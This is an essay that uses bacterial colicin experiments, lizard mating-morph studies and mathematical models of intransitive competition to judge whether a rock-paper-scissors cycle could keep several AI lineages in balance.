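The next table gives an invented case with three competitors, A, B and C, where κ sets the size of the differences between them. Their ratings are κ, 0 and −κ. A also has a cyclic advantage of 3κ² over B, as B does over C and C does over A. A's total advantage over B is therefore κ + 3κ², as is B's over C. A's total advantage over C is 2κ − 3κ², because the cyclic advantage there belongs to C. The last column gives the cyclic component's share of the sum of the squared advantages.

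| κ | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 82% |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 22% |

When the differences are largest, C beats A, which creates a cycle. Halving the differences turns the cycle into a hierarchy, even though the contest rule stays the same.

Cebra and Strang proved that, in general, the expected squared size of the ranked part shrinks in proportion to κ², and that of the cyclic part shrinks in proportion to κ⁴ or faster. The cyclic share therefore falls roughly in proportion to κ². They also proved that the chance of the competitors forming a complete hierarchy approaches 100 percent as κ goes to zero. The cyclic part shrinks even faster if the competitors differ in only one trait or if different traits do not interact.

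The proof requires that the advantage depend smoothly on the traits, that competitors be drawn independently from a population clustered closely around one point, and that who meets whom not depend on their traits. It also requires that the same change in traits would give any competitor near that point an edge over its neighbours.

The result changes when there is no shared direction of improvement. At an *interior equilibrium*, a balance point away from the limits of what is possible, no small change gives an advantage over the neighbours, so the linear term vanishes. Both parts then shrink in proportion to κ⁴, and cycles can survive among nearly identical competitors. The share of competition that remains cyclic depends on how strongly different traits interact, relative to how sharply performance falls away from the balance point. If a population is instead pressed against a limit, as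 when every runner would benefit from being faster but none can be, the shared direction remains and a hierarchy is likely.

Cebra and Strang tested this in simulations where better-performing agents left more offspring, each slightly different from its parent. In one set, random rules determined which agent had the advantage based on four traits. Even when the rules made the starting population almost entirely cyclic, the cyclic share had fallen to 6 percent by the last generation. They also used the game of chicken, where two players head for a collision and the one who swerves loses. Its equilibrium lies inside the range of possible strategies, and the cyclic share settled at roughly 10 percent. When offspring differed ten times as much from their parents, it stayed around 40 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is at the edge of that range, the share dropped quickly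 to zero.

These results suggest that a cycle among leading AI models is fairly unlikely if the models are similar and would all gain from the same improvements. They also suggest that cycles would be more likely in a mature industry, where everyone had used up the easy improvements and any further gain on one axis meant a similar loss on another.

A large limitation is that the contests must be smooth, meaning that a small improvement changes the outcome only slightly. The four-lineage example isn't smooth, since the smallest lead on an axis counts as much as the largest. If you divide all 16 scores by a hundred, the lineages become almost identical but the cycle remains. A single customer who always buys the slightly better model responds just as abruptly. A million customers with different needs probably respond more smoothly, with a few switching for each small improvement. A cyberattack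 that either works or fails may be closer to the abrupt case. Cebra and Strang acknowledge that their mechanism cannot explain hierarchy when payoffs are rough or competitors are diverse.

### How a bigger budget hides a trade-off

The first premise is that being better on one axis means being worse on another. This is true when a developer divides a fixed budget, because a chip that is training a more capable model cannot test its defences at the same time. It need not be true for two developers with different budgets.

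Suppose one developer has 100 units to spend and puts 60 into capability and 40 into defence. A second, also with 100, does the reverse. Comparing the two shows a trade-off. A third developer with 200 units can put 100 into each and lead both rivals on both axes. It still faces the trade-off, since another unit of defence would mean one less unit of capability, but that doesn't help its rivals.

For decades, biologists have expected every organism to face trade-offs, for instance between reproducing now and surviving until next year, but have often failed to find them in wild populations. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an explanation from van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986). If individuals differ more in how many resources they acquire than in how they divide them up, comparisons between individuals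 do not reveal the trade-off, even though each one faces it. A well-fed animal can have more young than a hungry one and also live longer.

Scarcity can restore the trade-off. Bliard and colleagues cite studies of several captive species that found no trade-offs when food was unlimited. Among Soay sheep, the drawbacks of breeding have been clearest in crowded populations and after harsh winters. If the same holds for AI, trade-offs would matter most when all developers were short of chips and electricity. They would offer little protection against a single developer with far more of both.

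This also makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy. A lineage that wins customers earns money to buy more chips, which can improve it on all four axes at once. Even if the trade-offs are real at the start, they could fail to hold the lineage back.

The extreme case is the *Darwinian demon*, which Law (1979) described as an organism that selection has improved in every respect at once. According to *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs*, it would have unlimited offspring and an unlimited lifespan. No such organism exists, which *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* attributes to universal trade-offs.

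But a lineage can end a cycle without being perfect. In the four-lineage example, A leads on every axis with scores of 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, which are far from unlimited. The impossibility of a perfect lineage therefore gives little assurance that a cycle will last.

Trade-offs also don't limit all species equally. *Different but equal*, a critique of a theory that treats species as equally fit, describes physical and ecological constraints as a boundary around the possible combinations of traits. Species should evolve towards this boundary, and improving one trait requires giving up another only once they reach it. A lineage still inside the boundary can improve on every axis by wasting less.

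For AI, a better training method or chip design could also move the boundary outward. If only one developer had it, that developer could beat its rivals on every axis, even if they had all reached the limit of the old methods and could improve on one axis only by getting worse on another. Its advantage would last until they copied the advance or found a better one.

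## Laboratory experiments with toxin-producing bacteria

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can go through about ten generations a day in the laboratory, so researchers can set up a real rock-paper-scissors cycle and see within weeks whether all its members survive. They can also change one condition and repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with an industry.

### What each strain pays

Some *E. coli* make a *colicin*, a toxin that kills related bacteria lacking protection against it. In *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, Hol, Voges and colleagues (2014) estimate that about half of natural *E. coli* can make at least one colicin and more than half resist at least one.

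The natural cycle has three members. *Producers* make a colicin and a protein that protects them from it. They release the colicin by bursting, which kills them, so only a small fraction do this at any time. *Sensitive* cells don't make the colicin and have no protection from it. *Resistant* cells are sensitive cells with a mutation in a surface protein through which the colicin enters. That protein also takes up nutrients, so the mutation usually slows growth.

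| Contest | Winner | How it wins | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer against sensitive | Producer | Its toxin kills the sensitive cells | Sensitive cells grow fastest because they spend nothing on weapons or protection |
| Sensitive against resistant | Sensitive | It grows faster | Resistant cells keep the toxin out but take up nutrients less well |
| Resistant against producer | Resistant | It grows faster | Producers have a weapon but pay for it in slower growth and burst cells |

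By growth alone, sensitive cells rank first, resistant cells second and producers last. The toxin turns this ranking into a cycle.

The cycle also requires resistance to slow growth, but by less than making the toxin does. If resistance didn't slow growth, sensitive cells would no longer outgrow resistant ones. If it slowed growth more than making the toxin does, producers would outgrow the resistant cells as well as killing the sensitive ones, and would beat both. So even if AI lineages face real trade-offs, one kind of defence that hinders them very little or very much could prevent a cycle.

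### Shaken flasks and undisturbed plates

Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial structure*, review a well-studied experiment that Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley, Marcus Feldman and Brendan Bohannan published in 2002. Kerr's team first checked two of the links in the cycle by growing strains together for a day. The resistant strain had 59 percent as many doublings as the sensitive strain in liquid, and 73 percent as many on a plate. It had about 1.9 times as many doublings as the producers in both. For the remaining link, the team confirmed that the colicin killed sensitive cells.

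They then put all three strains together in three environments:

- In a shaken flask of liquid, every cell could meet every other. Each day the team moved a small sample to fresh liquid.
- On an undisturbed plate, the strains began as separate droplets on a soft gel. Each day the team pressed the plate onto velvet and pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the pattern of patches.
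- On a mixed plate, they did the same but pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

The team ran three replicates of each environment for a week, or about 66 generations. In the flask, the sensitive strain became undetectable within about a day and the producers within about five days, leaving only the resistant strain. The mixed plate gave almost the same result. On the undisturbed plate, all three strains were still abundant at the end.

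The mixed plate makes the experiment convincing. Without it, the difference between flask and plate might have come from growing the bacteria in liquid instead of on a gel. Mixing spread the producers throughout the sensitive cells, and once the sensitive cells were gone, nothing was left that could outgrow the resistant strain. On the undisturbed plate, the killing happened only along the borders between patches. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive cells. Sensitive and resistant patches looked too similar for the team to see sensitive cells advancing on resistant ones, so they inferred this from the sensitive strain's lack of steady decline.

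The result fits the mathematical finding that a cycle needs limited movement, but the experiment lasted only a week. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao and colleagues argue that coexistence in this system would probably not have lasted, since the three strains' advantages over one another were unlikely to be equal. Hol and colleagues point out that the daily transfers removed the colicin that had built up, so producers had to keep replacing it, which slowed their growth. Removing the colicin helped the sensitive strain, and the cycle may have depended on it.

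### The same cycle inside mice

In 2004, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley tested the same competition in live mice. They gave 72 mice an antibiotic to clear out the gut bacteria most like *E. coli*, then gave each mouse one of the three strains. They housed the mice three to a cage, one carrying each strain, and let the bacteria spread between cagemates. In half the cages, the toxin-producing strain made colicin E1, and in the other half it made colicin E2.

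With colicin E1, the dominant strain in individual mice changed about a hundred times in total across the 12 cages over 12 weeks. As expected from the rock-paper-scissors cycle, producers tended to replace sensitive cells, resistant cells tended to replace producers, and sensitive cells tended to replace resistant ones. All three tendencies were statistically significant.

The evidence was weaker for colicin E2. Sensitive cells disappeared early and did not come back, so Kirkup and Riley had little chance to see whether they could displace the resistant strain. They therefore put a new mouse carrying sensitive bacteria into each cage after the resistant strain had taken over. The sensitive bacteria displaced the resistant strain in 11 of 16 mice, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

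Yet the cycle did not preserve all the strains. In the colicin E1 experiment, producers had disappeared from all but two cages by the seventh week. Strain diversity fell fastest within individual mice, more slowly within whole cages, and most slowly across the set of cages. One strain usually dominated a mouse at any given time, so a cage amounted to three patches, compared with dozens on one of Kerr's plates. With so few patches, chance can eliminate a strain from all of them.

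In the argument about AI, the mouse results support the second premise, that a cycle exists, but contradict the third, that the cycle preserves its members. If AI lineages competed in only a few large markets, their situation might be closer to that of the bacteria in caged mice than to that of the bacteria on a plate.

### When one toxin is stronger

In the natural cycle, the strains differ in both their weapons and their growth rates, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. Liao and colleagues built a cleaner cycle from three engineered strains, called red, green and blue. Each made a different colicin. Red's stopped cells from making proteins, green's cut up their DNA and blue's damaged their membranes. Each strain was immune to its own toxin and to the toxin of the strain it was meant to kill, but not to the third strain's. All three grew at similar rates.

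When the team paired the strains, red eliminated green before day 5, green eliminated blue by day 6, and blue eliminated red in 7 days. Red therefore had the strongest toxin and blue the weakest.

The team then mixed all three strains in equal amounts on plates, at five starting densities that spanned a ten-thousandfold range. Every day they copied each plate onto fresh gel. Blue, which had the weakest toxin, took over four of the five plates. It also won when a robot laid out the colonies in a regular grid. The strains coexisted longer when the team started with fewer cells, because each colony had room to grow large and the cells at its edge shielded those inside from the toxins.

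On the fifth plate, all three strains lasted the full 30 days. Blue had covered nearly all of it, but a small patch of green had survived red's first attack. The green spread back into blue's territory, and red then followed it. This single plate is the best laboratory evidence here that an unequal cycle can persist for a month.

Blue could plausibly have succeeded because it had the weakest toxin or because it killed red, the strongest strain. To separate these explanations, the team swapped the extra immunity genes so that the cycle ran in the opposite direction, but left the toxins unchanged.

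| | Original cycle | Reversed cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Red (strongest toxin) kills | green | blue |
| Green (intermediate) kills | blue | red |
| Blue (weakest toxin) kills | red | green |
| Strain that kills the strongest | blue | green |
| Winner | blue | blue |

Blue also won the reversed contest, as Frean and Abraham's theory of the survival of the weakest would suggest. If killing the strongest strain decided the winner, green should have won. Both times, blue killed its victim so slowly that the victim first wiped out the only strain that could kill blue.

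The team also simulated the contest on a grid of 150 × 150 sites, with 100 runs for each combination of toxin strengths. The outcome depended on the strength of the intermediate toxin. When it was nearly as weak as the weakest one, the intermediate strain usually won. When it was somewhat stronger, all three strains could coexist, and when it was nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest strain won. For the real strains, the model predicted that blue would probably win, with a small chance of coexistence, which matches the results on the plates.

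The strongest strain, red, never won when the strains started in an alternating grid, in stripes or in three separate clusters, although the clusters made coexistence more likely. It could win only when the strains started in concentric rings, with red in the centre, green around it and blue outside. Green then shielded red from blue, and if green killed all of blue before red broke through, red could safely kill green.

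The experiment gives some support to the idea that an AI lineage with a devastating attack might ruin its own position by removing the rival that kept its enemy in check. But this depends on the attack working against only one rival, which the engineers ensured by making each strain immune to two of the three toxins. The strains grew at similar rates, so the cycle did not come from a trade-off between toxin production and growth, and the experiment cannot show that such trade-offs produce cycles.

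Strains can also evolve to be weaker competitors. The news release *Bacteria develop restraint for survival in a rock-paper-scissors community* (2011) describes University of Washington experiments with a three-way cycle spread over 192 small pools. When bacteria migrated only between neighbouring pools, patches that grew faster disappeared sooner, which favoured restraint. Local migration therefore appears able to reverse the pressure against restraint that Frean and Abraham described.

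### How food and flow change the winner

The environment can determine whether the strains harm each other. Hol and colleagues put producers, sensitive cells and resistant cells into silicon habitats, each with 85 connected chambers a tenth of a millimetre wide. The sensitive cells barely grew on amino acids or a rich broth, but all three strains grew on glucose, even when sensitive cells were less than a fiftieth of a millimetre from growing producers.

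The producers were still making colicin on glucose but weren't releasing it. In the rich broth, 44 percent of the fast-growing cells that had started making colicin burst within five hours, but on glucose only 1 percent burst within a day. The team traced the difference to a regulatory protein called CsrA, which blocks production of the protein that bursts the cell. They changed two letters of the producers' DNA so that CsrA could no longer do this. The altered producers burst on glucose too, and the sensitive cells stopped growing.

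This is unusually clear evidence that the three strains coexisted on glucose because the producers did not release their toxin. Several AI lineages able to sabotage one another could likewise coexist without any rock-paper-scissors relation, as long as none of them did so.

Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, tested the natural cycle under more realistic conditions. They 3D-printed small chambers through which liquid flowed continuously, so they did not have to transfer the bacteria every day. They used three mixtures of amino acids and glucose and two flow speeds, with five chambers for each combination, and followed the strains for 14 days. All three mixtures met the conditions for a cycle, because sensitive cells grew fastest, producers grew slowest, and the producers' toxin killed sensitive cells.

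No clear cycle appeared in any of the chambers. Producers made up more than 80 percent of the bacteria after the first day when amino acids were plentiful, but never exceeded 10 percent when they were scarce. In the scarce condition, the sensitive strain dominated under fast flow, which washed the toxin away, while slow flow left enough toxin to favour the resistant strain for several days after the producers had crashed. With an intermediate mixture, the dominant strain varied from chamber to chamber.

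Complete extinctions were uncommon, but Kuhn and colleagues judged that the coexistence was temporary. They acknowledge that sampling once a day could have missed faster cycles or blurred together patches at different stages. Their simulations suggest another explanation, that the toxin spread too far. Coexistence broke down in the model when the toxin reached everywhere at once, even though the cells never moved. It also broke down when the toxin hardly spread, because producers gained too little from it. Cycles lasted only when the toxin had an intermediate range and an intermediate amount of it remained in the system.

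Keeping competitors apart is therefore not enough if their weapons can still reach everyone. This is a problem for the suggestion that national markets might protect a cycle among AI lineages, because a cyberattack might easily cross the borders that could separate their customers.

### What happens when a strain escapes its trade-off

All these experiments used three strains at a time, and the longest ran for 12 weeks. The researchers chose or built the strains to form a cycle, so the results can't show how often cycles arise by themselves. They are much better evidence about what happens once a cycle exists.

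Most of these experiments also test something different from the fourth premise, which concerns a lineage that improves in every way. Red's powerful toxin helped it against green but gave it no protection from blue. If that toxin had been even stronger, blue could still have killed red and the cycle would have remained.

The closest example of a broader improvement is in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* (Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues, 2014). The researchers used the same colicin system as Kerr's team but a different growth medium, in which sensitive and resistant cells grew at nearly the same rate. To get a cycle, they had to make the resistant strain produce a red fluorescent protein, which slowed growth by 13 to 24 percent.

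Researchers placed a drop of all three strains on a gel and checked after 48 hours which ones had reached the edge of the spreading colony. When the strains competed in a cycle and started in equal numbers, the sensitive strain lost its place at the edge and the other two remained. When the toxin producers started at a tenth of the others' numbers, all three reached the edge, but the model predicted that the sensitive strain would eventually dominate. In simulations, three strains could also share the edge without a cycle, so a cycle was neither enough for coexistence nor necessary for it over these short periods.

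The team then moved the growth handicap from the resistant strain to the sensitive one. The resistant strain now grew faster than both rivals and was still immune to the toxin. It made no toxin itself, but it no longer had a weakness that either rival could exploit. It was the only strain to reach the edge, whether the producers started at equal numbers or at a tenth. A growth difference of roughly a fifth was enough to replace the cycle with a single winner.

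Bacteria can evolve such improvements on their own. Kerr's team stopped their experiment after a week because many of the sensitive cells had evolved resistance, which their model did not allow for. They warned that the outcome could change if resistance hampered the new mutants much less than it hampered the original resistant strain.

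## Field studies of side-blotched lizards and wall lizards

Two species of lizard show what can happen outside the laboratory. In 1990, biologists began following a rock-paper-scissors cycle among side-blotched lizards in California. In Italy, common wall lizards have recently lost throat colours that had coexisted for millions of years, after a larger and more aggressive form spread.

### Three ways to get a mate

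The side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, lives in the western United States and northern Mexico. Its males come in three *morphs* (distinct forms within a species) that differ in throat colour and in how they get mates. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories containing many females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and stay close to their females. Yellow-throated males hold no territory. They look and behave like females, which lets them sneak onto other males' territories and mate there.

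| Contest | Winner | How it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Orange against blue | Orange | Takes territory, and the females on it, by force |
| Blue against yellow | Blue | Guards its females too closely for a sneaker to reach them |
| Yellow against orange | Yellow | Slips into territories too large for their owner to watch |

Winning here means fathering more young, so a yellow male can beat an orange one without ever fighting him.

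Sinervo and Lively (1996) reported the cycle in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, after studying lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked the lizards, mapped where each one lived and measured a male's success by the number of females on his home range. If several males' ranges overlapped a female's, they credited each male with a share of her. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again by 1995.

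The effect of neighbours on a male's access to females fit the same cycle. In 1992, a yellow male's share of females rose by 0.54 for each orange neighbour. In 1993, an orange male had sole access to 1.1 more females for each blue neighbour. Blue males gained a quarter of a female for each yellow neighbour. This is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are.

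Six years at one site is enough for only one turn of the cycle, so the colours could have come out in the right order by luck. The neighbour effects are better evidence, although a male who shares ground with a female has not necessarily fathered her young.

### Payoffs from longer records

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used yearly counts from the main population from 1990 to 2013. In 1999 they also set up three more populations on separate outcrops, each stocked with laboratory-bred young and each with a different colour as the most common. They then searched for the payoffs that, under the replicator equation, best reproduced the yearly changes in how common each colour was. Payoffs estimated this way reflect everything that affects how many sons reach adulthood, whereas earlier estimates counted only how many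 young each male fathered.

The table ranks the morphs from most to least successful when one of them is very common.

| Common morph | Earlier estimates | Friedman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | yellow, orange, blue | yellow, blue, orange |
| Blue | orange, blue, yellow | orange, yellow, blue |
| Yellow | blue, yellow, orange | blue, orange, yellow |

Both sets of estimates have the same winner in each row, and the winners form the expected cycle. The two sets differ in how a common morph does against its own kind. In the newer estimates, the common morph always comes last, with a payoff close to zero.

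That difference affects whether the cycle keeps the morphs alive. Under the earlier estimates, a few blue males in an orange population would die out unless yellow males limited the number of orange males. Under the newer ones, the blue males would increase because they were rare, and so would a few orange males in a blue population. The same is true of the other two pairs, so any two morphs could coexist without the third. An advantage to being rare would then explain much of the coexistence that people usually attribute to rock-paper-scissors. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this advantage may arise because females prefer rare males, or because young males of the common colour survive less well.

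If temperature and population density had stayed at their averages, the shares in this model would have settled at about 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow within five to eight years, even from a very uneven start. But hot or cool summers and crowded years kept moving the balance point. In many years it included only two morphs, so the third was in danger of local extinction until conditions changed. The observed shares of each colour swung back and forth every four to five years as the population kept shifting toward the new balance point.

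The weather also synchronized the four populations within ten generations, although they had started with very different mixtures of types. That weakens the protection that distance gave in the mathematical models, where a type that was losing in one place could survive in another. Separate AI markets might likewise synchronize if a worldwide chip shortage hit them all at once.

### Two gene variants instead of three

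All of this work assumed that the three morphs came from three variants of one gene. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) looked for the three variants but found only two.

The team compared the DNA of orange and blue males from a single population and found a notable difference in one stretch, next to the gene for the enzyme sepiapterin reductase. The enzyme helps to make an orange pigment as well as dopamine, serotonin and adrenaline, so a change in the gene's activity could alter colour and behaviour together. The stretch comes in two very different versions, O and B, and each lizard inherits two copies.

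| Throat | Males tested | Two copies of O | At least one copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Blue | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| Yellow with a blue patch | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All yellow | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The three blue males without B may be recording errors, since every blue male with a photograph on file had B. The four yellow males without B were unusually small and may have been passing through a yellow phase as they grew. In 23 years of field records, 77 percent of yellow males had the blue patch. If the small sample is typical, about 91 percent of yellow males carry B, which makes them genetically similar to blue males.

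Corl and colleagues propose that a male with B turns yellow and sneaks if he cannot get a territory, and turns blue if he can. Biologists call this *plasticity*, the ability of one set of genes to produce different forms in different circumstances. Earlier fieldwork fits the idea, because some yellow males turned permanently blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory came free.

If the proposal is right, blue and yellow should rise and fall together in the yearly counts. With three variants, each colour would tend to grow at the expense of both others. If 60 percent of the gene copies in a population are O and lizards mate at random, 36 percent of males have two copies of O and are orange, and the other 64 percent carry B. The team estimated from field data that 64 percent of the males carrying B become yellow, which would make about 41 percent of all males yellow and 23 percent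 blue. When O rises to 80 percent, orange rises to 64 percent, while yellow falls to 23 percent and blue to 13 percent.

In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow rose and fell together, and both moved strongly in the opposite direction to orange. Fourteen points are not many, and the link between blue and yellow was only moderately significant (p = 0.032). But the older three-variant genetic model predicts a link of the opposite sign, and the team found no other gene that set yellow males apart. That model looks wrong, although nobody has yet watched enough males grow up to say how often B carriers take each path.

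### Why the flexible version lasts longer

Corl and colleagues then simulated the game with each kind of inheritance, using payoffs from earlier field studies. They ran each version 1,000 times for 1,000 generations, or roughly 1,000 years for a lizard that matures in one year. In a population of 100, the results differed greatly between the kinds of inheritance.

| Inheritance | Trials in which a gene variant disappeared |
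|---|---|
| Three variants, one for each colour | 91% |
| Two variants, with 40% of B carriers becoming yellow | 3% |
| Two variants, with the mix of blue and yellow adjusted every generation | 0% |

In the three-variant version, chance can remove yellow permanently. In the two-variant version, yellow can vanish one year and return the next, because blue fathers carry everything needed to produce yellow sons. Orange can return in a similar way, since 33 of the 45 blue males in the genetic sample also carried a copy of O, and two parents who each carry a copy can have orange sons. In the third version, B carriers also switch towards whichever form does better against the current number of orange males. Real lizards would probably adjust less perfectly.

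The gap depends on population size and on how many B carriers become yellow. When 30 to 60 percent did, the two-variant version did better at every population size tested. At 70 to 80 percent, it did better only in small populations. When very few became yellow, orange took over, because blue cannot hold off orange alone. A population of 100 is also somewhat small compared with the 180 to 316 adults a year that Sinervo and Lively counted on their outcrop.

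The new genetics may also explain why the colours change so quickly. The three-variant model completed a cycle every 44 generations, while wild populations take about five years. One two-variant version took six generations. However, it used different payoffs from the versions in the table and made more males blue than would have been best for them. Friedman's team had already reproduced the short cycles with three variants, but only with the payoffs that heavily penalize common morphs. Some of that penalty could therefore be a side effect of assuming the wrong genetics.

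This weakens the best-known natural example supporting the third premise, that a cycle keeps all its members in existence. The lizards' game has three strategies but only two inherited lineages. One lineage plays two of the strategies, as a single AI developer might by selling both a powerful model and a cheap one. In simulations with three separate lineages at this population size, the lineages usually failed to keep one another in balance.

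Plasticity also makes it easier for a cycle to begin. If each strategy needs its own mutation, the second may eliminate the first before the third appears, as paper would replace rock if there were no scissors yet. Corl and colleagues point out that a single mutation producing two strategies at once avoids this problem. Three AI lineages that arrived one after another could face the same problem, unless the second displaced the first slowly enough for the third to arrive in time.

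### Where the lizards lost the game

The game is very old. The O and B stretches differ so much that genetic diversity there is about ten times the average for the rest of the genome, which is what you would expect if selection had preserved both for a long time. Ammon Corl and colleagues had already published a family tree of the species in 2010, using populations from California to Texas and from Washington State to Baja California Sur. All three morphs existed millions of years ago, and many populations still have them.

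Other populations have lost at least one morph. Corl counted eight independent losses of the three-morph system. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Evolutionary game of rock-paper-scissors may lead to new species*, the yellow morph disappeared first every time. Populations in the northwest have only orange males, and those on Anacapa Island, off southern California, have orange and blue. Body size then evolved rapidly in the populations that had lost morphs, perhaps because the remaining morphs no longer needed their adaptations for competing with the lost ones.

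The 2010 study described these losses as the disappearance of a yellow gene variant, but they now need a different explanation. Presumably the all-orange populations have lost B itself, while on Anacapa males with B no longer turn yellow. Anacapa also doesn't fit a pure cycle, in which orange should have eliminated blue once yellow was gone. Either rarity protects blue there, as in Friedman's payoffs, or something about the island does.

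Cold may explain many of the losses. Yellow males father most of their young late in the season, so a short, cool summer removes much of their advantage. Friedman and colleagues used summer heat to predict the mixture of colours across the species' range, and their predictions matched the observed frequencies reasonably well. Chelini, Brock and colleagues compared 49 populations in *Environmental drivers of sexual dimorphism in a lizard with alternative mating strategies* (2021) and also concluded that colder environments may contribute to the loss of morphs. Both studies are correlational, and the places they compared differ in many ways besides temperature.

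If this explanation is right, the cycle broke because a change in conditions made one strategy ineffective, not because any lizard improved. The fourth premise would then need more than the lack of a strategy that is best at everything, because a trade-off can persist while the value of each side changes. For example, if chips became so cheap that customers stopped caring about price, a lineage that survived by being cheap would lose its place in the cycle even if its rivals did not improve.

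### The new wall lizard

The common wall lizard, *Podarcis muralis*, is only distantly related to the side-blotched lizard. Its throat can be white, yellow or orange. Uller and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* that a new form of the species is eliminating the yellow and orange variants, which have coexisted with the white one for millions of years.

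The new form, which the researchers nicknamed the "Hulk", arose near present-day Rome and has spread along the coasts of Tuscany and Liguria, almost to the French border. It is larger than the older brown form, with a heavy head, green and black markings and a white throat. Its males usually win fights with males of the older form.

Lund University's *"Hulk lizard" knocks out ancient colour palette* reports data on more than 10,000 lizards from about 240 populations, though another participating institution gives the number of populations as 220. Yellow and orange throats disappeared wherever the new form spread, and some populations that once had all three colours now have only white.

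According to the University of Tasmania's *Italy’s wall lizards are losing their colours thanks to a ‘Hulk’ newcomer*, the genes for throat colour are not linked to those for the new form's green-and-black pattern, and lizards carrying yellow or orange appear to do worse once the new form arrives. This counts against a simpler explanation, *genetic hitchhiking*, in which the gene variant for a white throat would sit beside the genes for the new form and spread with them, even if throat colour made no difference to a lizard's success. The team could check this because they already knew which genes control each trait.

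Interbreeding also provides evidence that the colour loss was not a coincidence in one lineage. *Adaptive introgression reveals the genetic basis of a sexually selected syndrome*, by Feiner, Yang and colleagues, had found that the new form's traits tend to stay together when it breeds with other lineages, which helps the whole set spread quickly. The Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) reports that neighbouring lineages that acquired the green-and-black look through interbreeding also lost their yellow and orange throats.

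The researchers suggest that the new males dominate fights and access to mates so thoroughly that strategies which used to work no longer do. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the loss itself. The genetic evidence shows that yellow and orange are disappearing and makes hitchhiking unlikely, but it does not identify which encounters the yellow and orange lizards are losing.

### Whether the wall lizards had a cycle to lose

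In *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* (2020), Abalos, Pérez i de Lanuza and colleagues found no evidence that the wall lizard's colours mark different mating strategies, as biologists have often assumed from the example of side-blotched lizards. They followed a wild population in the eastern Pyrenees from 2006 to 2010 and put lizards of all three colours into ten outdoor enclosures. In the wild, lizards of different colours did not differ in how they used space or in how much the males' ranges overlapped with females' ranges. In the enclosures, they did not differ in social behaviour or breeding success.

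These results count against a rock-paper-scissors game but do not exclude one. Every enclosure started with equal numbers of each colour, because the team wanted to compare behaviour, not to test whether rare colours do better. At the balance point of a cycle, all three morphs should do equally well. The lack of any difference in behaviour is harder to reconcile with a cycle, because the side-blotched lizards' game depends on the morphs behaving differently.

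Wall lizards also seem to lack the flexibility that stabilizes the rock-paper-scissors game in side-blotched lizards. In *Strict ontogenetic control vs. environmental plasticity*, Sacchi, Scali and colleagues (2026) photographed 167 adults repeatedly over four years. The lizard had kept its colour in 211 of 216 recaptures (97.7 percent).

The takeover is therefore evidence about long-lasting balances in general, and only indirectly about cycles. It shows that a balance can survive ice ages and still fail when a new kind of competitor arrives. A few decades of coexistence among AI lineages would be much weaker evidence that their balance will last.

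It is also unclear whether the new form is superior on every axis. The evidence for its superiority concerns fights and mates, and a large, conspicuous, aggressive lizard may well need more food or face more danger from predators. In the abstract for a lecture, *Evolutionary origin and spread of a sexually selected phenotype*, Uller promises to explain what limits the spread of the form's traits, so they are probably not an advantage everywhere. As in the invented example with four lineages, a newcomer may be able to end a balance without leading on every axis.

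## Surveys of how often whole communities contain cycles

The toxin-producing bacteria and the side-blotched lizards became famous because they form cycles, so they cannot show how common cycles are. To measure that, researchers have to choose a community first and then determine which species wins in every pair. Few have done so, partly because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten species to 190 for twenty.

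Researchers who inferred competition from plant abundance found cycles at most sites, but those who measured competition pair by pair found cycles in fewer than a fifth of plant trios and almost no bacterial trios.

### How many cycles luck would produce

Suppose a coin toss decides the winner of each pair. Three competitors form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of results. Two are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are hierarchies. A trio therefore has a 25 percent chance of being cyclic, and ecologists often compare real communities with this figure. Larger groups contain many trios, so at least one cycle soon becomes almost certain as group size increases.

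| Competitors | Pairs | Trios | Chance of at least one cycle | Chance that one competitor beats all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 88% | 31% |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 98% | 19% |

With four or more competitors, the outcomes in the last two columns can occur together, because one competitor may beat all the others while three of those others form a cycle. A single cycle among six AI lineages would therefore be unremarkable, and it would not rule out an overall winner.

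### Eighteen plants in a Californian grassland

Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues (2017), in *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence*, measured competition among 18 annual plant species in Santa Barbara County. They sowed each species among increasing densities of each of the others and estimated how much the neighbours reduced its seed production. They combined these estimates with germination and seed survival rates in a model that predicts the outcome for all 153 pairs.

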